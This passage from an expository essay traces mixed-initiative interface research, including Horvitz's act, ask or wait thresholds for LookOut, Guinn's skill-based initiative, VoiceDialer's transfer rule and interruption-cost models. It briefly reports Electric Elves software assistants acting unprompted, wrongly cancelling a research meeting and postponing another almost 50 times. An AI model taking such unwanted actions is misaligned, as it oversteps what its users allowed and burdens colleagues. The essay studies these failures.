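The training set is another reason to want an error rate. Half of the 1,000 messages were about scheduling, and in most people's email the share is surely lower. A classifier trained on an even split will tend to overestimate the probability that a message is about scheduling unless somebody corrects for the difference. Suppose that only one in ten of the manager's messages calls for scheduling, and that LookOut gives a message a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds before reading any message are 1 to 9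 instead of the training set's even odds, so the corrected odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A program that acted on such messages would be wrong more than two times in three.

Horvitz mentions no such correction. Retraining on the user's own mail might have reduced the problem, because those messages would arrive in their natural proportions. Users could also raise the thresholds themselves.

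### Whether the principles divide work by skill

Later writers often describe the twelve principles as advice on who should do what. *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) summarises them as principles for "distributing agency within systems". Jiang and Arkin compare Horvitz's definition of mixed-initiative interaction with one by James Allen, the Rochester researcher who worked on TRAINS, and find in both the idea that "each agent contributes to the solution based on its knowledge and skills". That is a fair account of Allen's definition, but Horvitz's, as they quote it, covers methods that let users and automated services interleave their contributions efficiently and naturally toward a solution, without mentioning which of them is better at anything.

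None of the twelve principles has the program compare its own ability at a task with the user's, though three come close. Principle 1 compares automation with direct manipulation, and so in a sense the program with the user. But a designer makes that comparison once, when deciding whether a feature is worth building, and it concerns what the interface allows people to do. A running program can't use it to determine whether a particular manager would handle a particular client better than the software would. Under principle 8, the program does less when it is unsure and leaves the rest to the user, whether or not she is good at it. Principle 9 lets her improve the result, also without any estimate of her ability.

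The difference matters when the program is sure of the goal but worse than the user at the task. If the unhappy client writes, "Let's meet on Tuesday at 3," LookOut can be almost certain that the manager will want to schedule something, and it has an exact time, so under the 1999 rule it fills in Tuesday at 3. A rule that compared skills would leave the reply to her, because she knows that Tuesday is too late to calm this client down. If she probably doesn't want to schedule anything, LookOut should keep quiet, even though it might be far quicker than she is at working out which date "a week from Thursday" refers to.

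Horvitz's rule requires a value for each outcome, and a designer could account for skill by assigning a low value to action when the program is bad at the task. One could defend the common reading on this basis. However, Horvitz's examples of what should change the values are how absorbed the user is in other work, how much room she has on her screen and how rushed she is. These describe her situation, so they have more to do with availability than with relative capability.

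*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a book on search systems that hold a conversation, says that mixed-initiative systems "must follow" Horvitz's principles, a stronger claim than his own that they "show promise". Designers have adopted the principles selectively. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* examined 36 systems that help analysts explore data through charts. Designers most often adopted the principle of letting users refine the results (19 systems), followed by adding significant value through automation (16). The review calls the coverage of Horvitz's list "narrow" and connects this with how little control the systems gave their AI components, which mostly made recommendations.

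By 2007, Horvitz was paying more attention to what each party contributes. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, he wrote that partners in a joint activity need a shared understanding of what each will contribute and when.

### The essays that did compare skills

The explicit criterion of skill comes from another 1999 publication, *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of three short essays by Allen, Horvitz and Curry Guinn in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. In her introduction, Marti Hearst described a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, "contributes what it is best suited at the most appropriate time". She had become interested in the subject through AIDE, a program that helped people explore data with statistics software by making suggestions and following the user's guidance on what to do next. Allen's definition was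 similar. He wrote that each agent should "contribute to the task what it does best", and that in the most general case the parties would negotiate their roles while solving the problem.

Horvitz's own essay, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, begins much as his paper on the principles does, by describing the dispute between supporters of agents and supporters of direct manipulation and proposing to interweave the two approaches. Readers probably came to attribute Allen's criterion to Horvitz because all three essays appeared together and two of the three authors were also writing about planning and dialogue.

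Allen also distinguished levels of initiative, three of which Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002) illustrate in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*. At one of the basic levels, unsolicited reporting, a party volunteers information out of turn. For example, an automated phone line for ordering pizza asks what size the caller wants, he replies that he would like sausage, and the system records the topping and asks about the size again. Another level allows either party to open a subdialogue, as when the system has not understood an answer and asks for clarification. At the most sophisticated level, the parties negotiate over who should have the initiative, as when a husband and wife both come home with news and he asks whether she wants to go first.

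LookOut volunteered information and started short exchanges, such as asking the manager whether she wanted an appointment. But it never negotiated over who should lead. It had no way to ask whether she or LookOut should arrange the appointment, which is the question a comparison of their skills would answer.

In *Mechanisms for Mixed-Initiative Human-Computer Collaborative Discourse* (1996), Guinn argued that the initiative should always pass to the participant "best able to handle the current task". He assigned initiative separately for each goal, so one party could lead the search for a faulty wire while the other led the search for a switch. For each goal, a program estimated how likely its own best approach was to succeed and how likely its partner's was. The program had no direct access to what its partner knew, so it used a rough model of how much the partner knew about each kind of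 evidence.

Guinn tested the method on a murder mystery with 22 suspects, in which two programs each held some of the clues. The following figures are invented, but the calculation is his. Suppose that the murderer must have had a motive and access to the poison, and that half of the suspects had a motive and a quarter had access. Without clues, each suspect has a 1 in 22 chance of being guilty. A motive alone raises this to 2 in 22, because it rules out half of the suspects, and access alone raises it to 4 in 22. Guinn combines clues by multiplying the chances that each one fails to identify the murderer. If the first program has clues showing that its top suspect had both, its estimate is 1 − (20/22 × 18/22), or about 26%. If the second program's clues show only that its top suspect had a motive, there is still a one in four chance that he also had access, so its estimate is 1 − (20/22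 × 21/22), or about 13%, and the first program leads. If the first program's suspect turns out to be innocent, its next choice is compared with the second program's top suspect, and the lead may change.

Across 5,008 simulated conversations, pairs that passed the lead in this way solved the murder in 44.5 seconds on average, after examining 3.4 suspects. Pairs that settled each conflict at random took 82.4 seconds and examined 6.2 suspects. In a separate mathematical analysis, Guinn compared his method with choosing the more knowledgeable party at the start and leaving it in charge throughout, which is roughly what a list like Fitts's recommends. His method, which compares the two parties again after each failure, did 15 to 20% better. Disagreement also helps in one of the sample conversations. The two programs defend different choices of suspect by stating what they have proved, which gives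 one of them enough information to name the murderer.

These results support comparing skills task by task, but only under favourable conditions. Both parties were programs, so neither could be busy or resent giving up the lead, and being good at the task only meant having more of the clues. Guinn acknowledged that the final test had to be a system that talked with people. He was helping to build two such systems, a programming tutor and a trainer for army tank mechanics. He expected to estimate a mechanic's knowledge initially from factors such as rank and years of experience.

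His 1999 essay discussed evaluation, including how to build test sets and which measures to use. It distinguished descriptive models of dialogue from prescriptive ones. A descriptive model should reproduce how people actually pass the initiative, so researchers can check it against transcripts. A prescriptive model proposes how people should pass it, and the natural test is whether the work goes better. Horvitz's principles are prescriptive, and nobody had yet tested them that way.

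In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) regard mixed-initiative interaction as more sophisticated than function allocation, but complain that in practice it still centres on who gets each task and who has the authority to act. They see the influence of Sheridan and Verplank's scale in Allen's levels. They argue that good teammates also help with each other's tasks, for instance by mentioning that they are running late or that it has started to rain. A designer should therefore ask what each party needs from the other while it works. In their example, a person who has to approve a computer's choice needs to know the reasons for it and how confident the computer is. LookOut did fairly well on reasons, since the manager had the email in front of her and could see where a date came from, but she could judge its confidence only from whether it asked first or went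 ahead.

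## The rule for acting, asking or doing nothing (1999)

Most of Horvitz's principles are general advice, but he turned one of them, on weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties, into a calculation. A program starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to want a service. It then compares the expected utility of providing the service, asking about it and leaving the user alone. An action's expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

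### Acting or doing nothing

G is the goal the user may have, and E is the program's evidence. In LookOut, the goal is to schedule something or see the calendar, and the evidence is the text of an email. The program estimates p(G|E), the probability that the user has the goal given the evidence. A stands for acting and ¬ for "not". The user may or may not have the goal, and the program may or may not act, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility between 0 and 1. Here are some invented values for the manager and her assistant.

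| Outcome | Utility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts an appointment that the manager wants | u(A,G) | 1 |
| The assistant drafts an appointment that she doesn't want | u(A,¬G) | 0.2 |
| The assistant does nothing, and she has to enter the appointment herself | u(¬A,G) | 0.4 |
| The assistant does nothing, and she wanted nothing | u(¬A,¬G) | 0.9 |

With p as shorthand for p(G|E), the expected utilities of acting and of not acting are:

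eu(A|E) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A|E) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

For the manager, acting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p and doing nothing is worth 0.9 − 0.5p. On a graph with p along the bottom, these are two straight lines, one rising and one falling. They cross at the action threshold, p*, and above it acting has the higher expected utility. To find p*, set the two expected utilities equal and collect terms:

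p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The manager is 0.7 worse off with an unwanted appointment than if she were left alone, which is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). She is 0.6 better off when the assistant enters a wanted appointment than when she enters it herself, which is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). The threshold is therefore 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54.

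The threshold depends only on the ratio of this loss to this gain. A designer can therefore skip the four utilities and estimate how many useful appointments make up for a useless one, which here is about 1.2.

Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, published the same rule in 1975 for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Their equations, which *The threshold model revisited* reproduces, match Horvitz's, with a disease in place of the goal and a treatment in place of the action.

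### Asking first

Asking the user adds a third line to the graph. In this example, D stands for dialog, u(D,G) is 0.85 and u(D,¬G) is 0.7. If the manager wants the appointment, being asked is slightly worse than just getting it, because she has to answer. If she doesn't want it, a question bothers her much less than an unwanted draft. The expected utility of asking is then 0.7 + 0.15p.

The line for asking crosses the line for doing nothing at a probability of about 0.31, and the line for acting at about 0.77. The assistant should therefore do nothing below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.77, and act above 0.77. The old threshold of 0.54 no longer matters because it lies in the range where asking is best.

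Horvitz gives an example with different thresholds in a patent on the method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*. The program waits if a message scores below 0.4 and acts if it scores above 0.7, so it asks about one that scores 0.6. An email wishing Bob luck with his new venture would score low, and one announcing a departmental meeting at 5 p.m. on October 23 would score high.

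Asking is worthwhile only if questions don't annoy the manager too much. At the point where acting and doing nothing are equally good, asking is better than either by 0.15. If questions annoyed her more, so that asking was worth 0.15 less whether or not she wanted the appointment, the assistant should never ask and would go back to the single threshold of 0.54.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, extend this reasoning to any number of options. If each option's value changes linearly with p, the program should choose the option with the highest value at the current p. An option that is never the best at any p can be dropped. Tang and colleagues also point out that the best choice need not move from asking to assisting to acting as p rises, because the order depends on the drawbacks of each option in the particular case.

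Doctors face much the same choice when they decide whether to do nothing, order a test or start treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how a test splits the single threshold into two. The medical equations include the test's accuracy, meaning how often it misses a disease that is present and how often it finds one that isn't. Horvitz's version has no equivalent term. It gives asking one value if the user has the goal and another if she doesn't, and those two numbers have to account for any chance that she misunderstands or ignores the question.

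### Busy and hurried users

Horvitz expected the utilities to change with the user's situation. If the manager is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment does more harm, so u(A,¬G) falls. If she is in a hurry, having to do the work herself is worse than usual, so u(¬A,G) falls. The table shows how the thresholds change, again with invented values.

| Situation | Changed values | Act-or-wait threshold without asking | Waits below | Acts above |
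|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Busy | u(A,¬G) = 0, u(D,¬G) = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Hurried | u(¬A,G) = 0.1, u(D,G) = 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

When the manager is busy, the assistant should ask less often. The threshold for acting stays at 0.77 only because this example assumes that a needless question and a needless appointment become worse by the same amount. When she is in a hurry, the assistant should speak up sooner and act without asking more often, because answering takes time she doesn't have.

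People are often busy and hurried at once, and the two conditions move the act-or-wait threshold in opposite directions. With u(A,¬G) at 0 and u(¬A,G) at 0.1, the threshold is 0.50, close to its original value. A program that detects only that the manager is under pressure therefore can't determine whether to raise or lower the threshold.

### Adding skill to the rule

Horvitz's equations have no separate term for how well the program does the job, but one is easy to add. Let q be the probability that the assistant does the task correctly if the manager wants it done. Suppose a correct job is still worth 1 but a botched one is worth only 0.1, because she has to find the mistake and then do the work herself. The value of acting when she wants the task done is then q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.1, or 0.1 + 0.9q.

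At q = 0.7, a wanted action is worth 0.73. Its advantage over leaving the task to the manager shrinks from 0.6 to 0.33, and the threshold for acting rather than waiting rises from 0.54 to 0.7 ÷ 1.03, or about 0.68. At q = 0.33, a wanted action is worth about 0.4, the same as leaving the task to her. Below that value of q, the assistant should never act, even if it is certain what she wants, because she does better alone.

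This makes the comparison depend on relative capability, since u(¬A,G) now stands for how well the manager does the task herself, minus the effort it takes her. That might be 0.4 for a routine internal meeting and 0.8 for the unhappy client, whom she knows how to placate. In the client's case, the assistant should act only if it would get the task right more than 78% of the time. Otherwise it should leave her to answer the client's "Let's meet on Tuesday at 3", however obvious the goal is.

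If the manager says yes to an appointment, the assistant learns that she wants one but is no more likely to get it right. At q = 0.7, asking and then attempting the task is worth 0.58 if she wants the appointment. The assistant should then wait if the probability that she wants it is below 0.53, ask if it is between 0.53 and 0.77, and act if it is higher. It would be more useful to ask whether she would rather handle this client herself.

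Finding q is difficult. An obvious way is to count how often users correct the program's drafts, but Horvitz describes no such count for LookOut.

### The timing of an offer

The rule so far determines whether to offer help but not when. An offer distracts a user who is still reading an email, and a user who has already opened her calendar doesn't need it. Horvitz therefore had LookOut record how long people spent on a message before they started scheduling by hand.

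The delay rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, slowly for short messages, steeply for medium ones and then levelling off. LookOut used a standard curve by default, but it could instead fit a series of straight lines to its own user's habits, or wait for a fixed time that she chose. Horvitz and Jacobs add some refinements in *Learning by observing a user's activity*, a patent on the method. The program should count only the new text in a message, leaving out the earlier emails quoted below it. It could also consider how many dates the message mentions and how early the first one appears, and the user could set a minimum and a maximum delay.

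The evidence for the curve is thin. Horvitz recorded the timing of several users but plotted the results of only one, on a graph that stops at 2,500 bytes, or roughly 400 words. He also measured when people began to schedule, which isn't necessarily when they would have welcomed an offer. Someone who spends eight seconds on a message may have finished reading after four and spent the rest looking for the calendar button, in which case an offer after four seconds would have saved them the search.

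Horvitz suggests two ways of combining timing with the rule. A program can apply the rule first and then hold back its offer until the delay has passed, or it can let the utilities change from second to second. The second method is more general, and Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel used a similar one for email alerts in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. Their program estimates what the user is probably attending to and uses that to calculate the expected loss from interrupting her. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the manager is writing a report and would lose five minutes if interrupted, and a 40% chance that she is idle and would lose nothing. The expected loss is three minutes, so the program should hold back an alert unless she would lose more than that from the delay.

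The simple rule also leaves out the value of waiting. A program that does nothing now can still act later, when it may know more. Tang and colleagues therefore count the chance to observe further and step in later as part of the value of silence. If the assistant can learn within ten seconds whether the manager opens her calendar, it should be slower to interrupt than the threshold of 0.54 implies.

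### Who sets the values

The calculation depends on good utilities, and it isn't obvious how to choose them. LookOut's designers chose default values, but users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is assuming some set of utilities, even without working them out.

In the patent, for instance, he imagines a wary user who won't accept automatic action below 90%, and a more trusting one who accepts it at 70%. If the choice is only between acting and waiting, the wary user treats an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. For the trusting user, the ratio is about 2.3. Few people would think of their preferences in these terms, and some might change the setting if they saw the ratio beside it.

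Decision theorists usually measure utilities with the standard gamble. Entering an appointment herself is worth 0.4 to the manager if she is indifferent between doing that and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. Hui and Boutilier, in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, argue that people find such questions hard to answer, especially about software they have never used. What people expect to like can also differ from what they turn out to like. Hui and Boutilier tested this with a PowerPoint toolbar that suggested text styles. Thirteen people answered questions about imagined versions of the toolbar, while eight tried each version on ten small tasks before choosing between them. Hui and Boutilier found that trying the versions helped people understand the odds and appreciate the value of repeated help. However, the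 groups were small, and each comparison took twenty tasks, far more than most people would accept when installing a calendar program.

A recent alternative is to have a language model estimate the values. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes Gumbo, an assistant that reads the user's screen, builds up a list of statements about her and suggests ways to help. It applies Horvitz's rule to each suggestion. The model estimates the probability that she will find the suggestion useful, the benefit if she does, the harm of a useless interruption and the harm of missing a useful one. Nobody has to fill in a table of utilities for every possible service. But the program now also has to guess the user's preferences, and a wrong guess about how much she minds interruptions will affect all its suggestions.

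Medicine still has no consensus on how to determine the treatment threshold, despite several attempts to measure it, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. Doctors and patients weigh the risks differently, and the right threshold changes as the patient gets better or worse.

Users could also control the assistant without using probabilities. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) recommends letting people specify when an AI should step in, using conditions they can observe, such as a period of inactivity. "Offer help if I have been stuck for two minutes" is easier to understand than "offer help above 70%". But the program then acts on weaker evidence. As the Lumière team knew, a user may pause because she needs help or because someone has walked into her office.

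### Errors in the probabilities

A program with perfect utilities can still choose badly if its probabilities are wrong. Small errors near a threshold do little harm because the options on either side are worth almost the same there, but large errors matter more. Because LookOut's training messages were evenly split, it could estimate a probability of 80% when the true probability was about 31%. With the manager's utilities, the assistant would then act on a message that barely justifies asking a question.

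The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Users should want help with about 80% of the messages that a program scores at 80%. Gumbo's designers measured calibration for its statements about users with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turns out to be true. Lower is better, and a program that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Gumbo's underlying model scored 0.17 in a test on 18 people's emails, but when five people used Gumbo on their own computers, the score was 0.28, worse than always answering 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which the designers preferred to too much. These scores are also for statements such as "P4 is unhappy with their job", whereas the rule needs the probability that a particular suggestion will be useful.

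A program also gets uneven feedback on its mistakes, because users reject a bad offer but may give no sign that they needed help when the program stays silent. Tang and colleagues warn that a program trained only on visible reactions will come to favour moments when people readily accept offers and overlook other people who would have benefited. LookOut partly avoided this because users who wanted the calendar would usually open it themselves, which the program could detect, but many other needs don't lead to an action that a program can detect.

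A fixed threshold doesn't work, even with accurate probabilities, if the stakes change along with the probabilities. *The threshold model revisited* considers cases where the probability of a disease and the value of treating it are related. The same can happen with email. Suppose important clients write formally and give exact dates. The assistant will then be most confident about the messages where a mistake would do the most damage, and a single threshold for all messages will be too low for those clients.

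A single probability also doesn't show why the assistant is unsure. The assistant may give a message 50% because the wording is vague, and then a question will resolve the doubt. Or the manager may not have decided whether to meet the client, and then asking her only adds to the pressure. *Vision* (2026) proposes that assistants should consider what they don't know and whether more interaction is likely to resolve it. Tang and colleagues argue mathematically that a question, though it may still be polite, has no value as a source of information unless an answer could change what the program believes, what it is allowed to do or how much its options are worth.

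### Repeated offers and late answers

The rule evaluates one possible service at a time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes this as a limit of mixed-initiative systems in general, which decide whether to offer a particular service or notification within a bounded interaction. A program that applies the rule to every email may interrupt the user too often over a day, even if the rule justifies each interruption.

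Gumbo's designers found that too many suggestions passed the test. The rule treated each suggestion as independent, although the tenth in an hour is less welcome than the first. They added a limit of one suggestion a minute, which still allows 480 in an eight-hour day. A more principled fix would be to increase the penalty for an interruption with each recent one. If a second useless appointment annoys the manager twice as much as the first, its act-or-wait threshold rises from 0.54 to 0.70.

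Questions can also go unanswered. Suppose that the manager responds to only half of the assistant's questions, and that when she wants an appointment but doesn't respond, she enters it herself. The value of asking when she wants the appointment then falls from 0.85 to about 0.63. The assistant should now ask only when the probability that she wants it is between 0.47 and 0.57, a much narrower range than before. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe argue that LookOut's rule ignores late or missing replies, so it would need changes wherever delays do harm.

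They had learned this from Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for their research group at the University of Southern California. An early version learned from each user's past choices when to ask and when to act. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then had it act on its own after five minutes without a reply, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times. These failures aren't evidence against Horvitz's rule, because the early version didn't use it. But a program that applied the rule to each five-minute delay separately could easily postpone a meeting over and over in the same way.

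Scerri and colleagues had the assistant choose among plans instead of single actions. An assistant might ask the user, postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes to give her time to reply, and decide for itself only if she still hasn't answered. To compare plans, it takes the expected quality of the decision at each moment, subtracts the harm done by waiting until then and by any postponement, and weights the result by the probability that an answer comes at that moment. They report that the new version ran 24 hours a day for months and made sensible choices.

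The right response to silence depends on the stakes. Mutlu's lectures, *AI as Design Material*, teach Horvitz's rule as "act, ask or wait" and use the Apple Watch as an example. When the watch detects a fall, it asks whether the wearer is all right, and it calls the emergency services if there is no answer within 60 seconds. Mutlu describes the threshold for calling as high, but Horvitz's formula suggests it should be low. If calling an ambulance for a real fall does a hundred times as much good as a needless call does harm, the watch should call once the probability of a real fall is above about 1%. Silence is also evidence, since someone who doesn't answer after a fall is more likely to be hurt, while a manager who doesn't answer a question about her calendar is probably just busy.

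### Other people and actions that can't be undone

Horvitz defined the utilities from the user's point of view. That was reasonable for LookOut, whose drafts nobody else saw, but an assistant that sends invitations also affects the people who receive them. The Electric Elves' 50 delays inconvenienced the colleagues in the meeting room much more than the user who was running late. A designer can include effects on other people in the utilities, as Scerri and colleagues did for the whole team. However, a user who sets her own thresholds has little reason to consider the time of a client she will never meet again.

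The calculation is harder to rely on when an action can't be undone. Suppose the assistant may send a confidential document to a client, and sending it by mistake would be 100 times as bad as sending it correctly would be good. The formula then raises the threshold for acting to 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%, so the program should act at a probability of 99.5% but not at 98%. Checking whether its estimates are accurate enough to tell the two apart would take hundreds of similar cases, and few designers will have that many for rare, serious mistakes.

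One reply is to exclude some actions from the calculation. Tang and colleagues let the program choose only among actions that the user has verifiably authorised, so no expected benefit can make up for missing permission. The program may ask for permission, but it may not infer it from her behaviour, such as her acceptance of similar actions in the past. They also rule out any action whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a fixed level. This second limit is weaker protection than the first, because it relies on the kind of estimate that is hardest to check.

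Scerri and colleagues reached a similar solution in practice. Users of the Electric Elves wanted guarantees, so the team let them forbid particular actions or require the system to consult them in particular circumstances. The manager could forbid the assistant to cancel any meeting with her director, whatever the probabilities.

Designers can also limit what the program does when it acts. Gumbo carries out as much of a suggestion as it can without irreversible side effects, so it may look for a place to rent a suit but doesn't order one. LookOut's drafts worked the same way. A wrong guess then does less harm, so the threshold for acting is lower and the program can help more often, but the user still has to take the last step herself.

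## Adding skill, availability and willingness to the decision (2000 to 2019)

Under Horvitz's 1999 rule, a program estimates what the user wants, and the designer's table of utilities has to cover everything else, including how well the program will do the job, how busy people are, and whether they mind dealing with a machine. Over the next two decades, his group at Microsoft Research tried to estimate these things from data. Their fullest attempt was for a telephone directory program that a receptionist could take over from.

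### The calls VoiceDialer couldn't handle

Microsoft employees who called directory assistance reached VoiceDialer, a speech recognition program. The caller said a name, and the program tried to match it to one of over 20,000 entries and put the call through. If it was unsure, it could ask the caller to confirm a name or spell it. It allowed at most four rounds of these questions, and after too many mistakes it passed the call to a human operator. An automated system's decision to pass a case to a person is now called deferral. VoiceDialer's limits were the same for every call, even if all the operators were free and the call was clearly going badly.

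In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) looked for a better rule in a year's log of about 60,000 calls. VoiceDialer connected 45% of callers to the person they named, while 25% pressed a key to ask for an operator and 13% hung up. The program transferred the rest itself, 12% after too many mistakes and 6% after classifying the name as not in the directory. Horvitz and Paek reported a 66% success rate among callers who neither hung up nor asked for an operator, although these percentages imply about 71%.

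Horvitz and Paek used Bayesian networks like the one in Lumière to predict how each call would end, rather than using such averages to give the whole job to one side, as a list like Fitts's would. Each time the caller spoke, the speech recogniser produced a list of candidate names with confidence scores. The spread of the scores helped predict the outcome, as did whether the same name kept appearing across attempts. The researchers trained separate networks for each of the four rounds, and further networks to predict how long the call would last given each possible ending.

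After the first round, the networks picked the right ending out of five for 86% of the calls held out for testing, 17 percentage points better than always guessing the most common ending. Accuracy fell to 69% in the third round, perhaps because the easy calls had already ended. First-round predictions of call length were off by an average of about 4 seconds for calls that VoiceDialer completed and about 10 seconds for calls it gave up on after too many mistakes.

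VoiceDialer also became less skilled as employees left and new ones arrived, recognising fewer names until someone retuned it. If the company kept retraining the networks on recent calls, their predictions would reflect these changes, so the program would hand over more calls when it was working poorly.

### The transfer rule

Horvitz and Paek's basic rule minimises the caller's time. It compares the operator route, meaning the wait for an operator plus the time the operator takes, with the expected time if the caller stays with the program. Staying may still end with an operator, so the calculation has two parts:

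expected time if the caller stays = Σ p(ending) × time, over endings where the program succeeds, + Σ p(ending) × (time + operator route), over endings where an operator takes over

The program transfers the call as soon as this figure exceeds the figure for the operator route. One sentence in the paper states the comparison backwards, but the formula and the results make the intended direction clear. The comparison includes only the time still to come, so a caller who has already wasted a minute gets no priority for it.

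Suppose, with invented numbers, that VoiceDialer has a 0.6 chance of connecting a caller in 20 more seconds. Otherwise it will fail after 40 seconds and pass her to an operator. If the operator route takes w seconds, staying with VoiceDialer takes on average 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (40 + w), or 28 + 0.4w, seconds. The program should transfer her at once if w is less than this average, which happens when w is under about 47 seconds.

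In this example, the limit is the expected time with the program divided by the program's chance of success, so the limit changes a good deal as the call goes on.

| VoiceDialer's chance of success | Expected seconds with the program | Transfer at once if the operator route takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 24 seconds |
| 0.6 | 28 | 47 seconds |
| 0.3 | 34 | 113 seconds |

The rule thus combines skill with availability. At quiet times, the operator should take even calls that the program would probably complete. When the queue is two minutes long, the program should continue with a call even if it will probably fail, because the caller loses little by letting it try.

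### What the simulations left out

Horvitz and Paek tested the rule by replaying logged calls with different assumed waits for an operator. They began with callers who had eventually asked for one. With no wait, the rule would have transferred all of these callers before they asked. This follows from the assumptions, since any further time with the program is wasted if a perfect operator can answer immediately. The share transferred early fell along an S-shaped curve as the wait grew to two minutes. A second simulation included everyone who had ended up with an operator for any reason. In this group, the share fell more slowly, and the average saving was larger but varied more. Applying the rule at each round also shortened the average call with waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds.

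The first two simulations covered only calls that had ended with an operator, so they can't show how often the rule would have taken a caller away from VoiceDialer just before it succeeded. That is the most important mistake to count. Horvitz and Paek also didn't try the rule on live callers, who might have behaved differently if the program had kept transferring them to an operator.

They also estimated the program's ability afresh for each call but assumed that operators always give immediate, accurate help. In the example above, if operators misdirected one call in ten and the caller had to start the operator route again, the limit would fall from 47 to 42 seconds. This change is small, but the assumption would matter much more in a job where people often make mistakes. The researchers acknowledged that automation sometimes catches up with human experts, and that a more general method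 would have to consider the abilities of everyone involved.

Another simplification was to treat the queue as fixed. One transfer hardly affects it, but a rule that sends many callers to the operators at a busy time makes everyone wait longer. An earlier version of the work, Paek and Horvitz's *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (2004), had combined predictions of failure with a mathematical model of the queue. Both versions add the transfer rule to an existing program, whereas some later researchers train the program and its deferral rule together.

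### Callers who would rather talk to a person

The basic rule counts a second with VoiceDialer the same as a second on hold. Horvitz and Paek knew that callers might disagree, because repeated errors are frustrating and some people dislike talking to a machine. They sketched a fuller rule that gives separate dollar costs to time with the program and time in the queue, and adds the cost of the operator and of losing a caller who hangs up.

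Willingness can change the decision a lot. Suppose the caller in the example minds a second with the program twice as much as a second on hold. The limit then doubles to about 93 seconds, so the program should transfer her even when the queue is fairly long.

The company's preferences have the opposite effect. If it values an operator's work on a call as highly as 30 seconds of the caller's time, the original limit of 47 seconds falls to 17. If it values that work at more than 47 seconds of the caller's time, the program should never transfer the caller early, even if an operator is free. Horvitz and Paek let the company set these values, so being able to press a key to reach an operator gives callers some protection against a company that cares more about its wage bill than their time.

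Horvitz and Paek proposed asking callers how much they would pay to avoid a frustrating call, but they didn't collect the figures. They also had no model of how long callers would wait on hold before hanging up. The 25% of callers who asked for an operator are some evidence that willingness matters, though many may have asked because the program was failing rather than because they disliked it.

### What an interruption costs

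A call centre can measure its operators' availability by looking at the queue. An office worker has no queue to look at, so a program has to infer whether she can be disturbed. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), described a way to put a price on this. As in the group's earlier work on email alerts, the program weights the loss in each state she might be in by the probability of that state. The loss is now the number of dollars she has said she would pay to avoid a particular kind of interruption:

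expected cost = Σ p(state | evidence) × cost of this interruption in that state

Suppose the manager has a 70% chance of being in concentration and a 30% chance of being idle. She would pay $2 to avoid a phone call while concentrating and 10 cents while idle, so a call has an expected cost of $1.43. She might pay only 20 cents to avoid a silent note in the corner of the screen while concentrating and nothing while idle, so a note has an expected cost of 14 cents. If the news is worth 50 cents more to her now than at lunchtime, when she would find it anyway, the program should show the note instead of calling.

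The group built a system along these lines, the Notification Platform, which Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues described in a 2003 overview, *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*. For each message, it compared every available device and type of alert, allowing for the chance that the user would miss the alert or get only part of the information. It then picked the option with the highest value after subtracting the harm of disruption, or sent no alert if every option's value was negative. A device could also hold a message until a deadline and deliver it earlier if a good moment came.

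To train models of interruption, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people at work for five hours each while software recorded their computer activity, their calendars, the sounds in the room and which way they were facing. Each person then watched the video and marked when an interruption would have been slightly, moderately or highly disruptive. The models picked the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common level.

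These figures are probably too high. The researchers divided the recordings into two-second slices and chose the test slices at random. The first person's level changed only about once every 90 seconds, so most test slices had near-identical neighbours in the training data. Each model also did worse than simple guessing on the other person, with accuracies of 28% and 32%. A model trained on three people did better, but those three included the two it was tested on, so its results don't show how it would work for someone new.

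In *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible replaced the video with a small window that occasionally appeared, with the sound of a harp, and asked whether the user was busy. After several weeks, the models for four users were right between 70% and 87% of the time. The two users who gave the most answers had the most accurate models. But the program had to interrupt people to learn when not to interrupt them, and in interviews they called its questions somewhat annoying.

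### Interruptions people want

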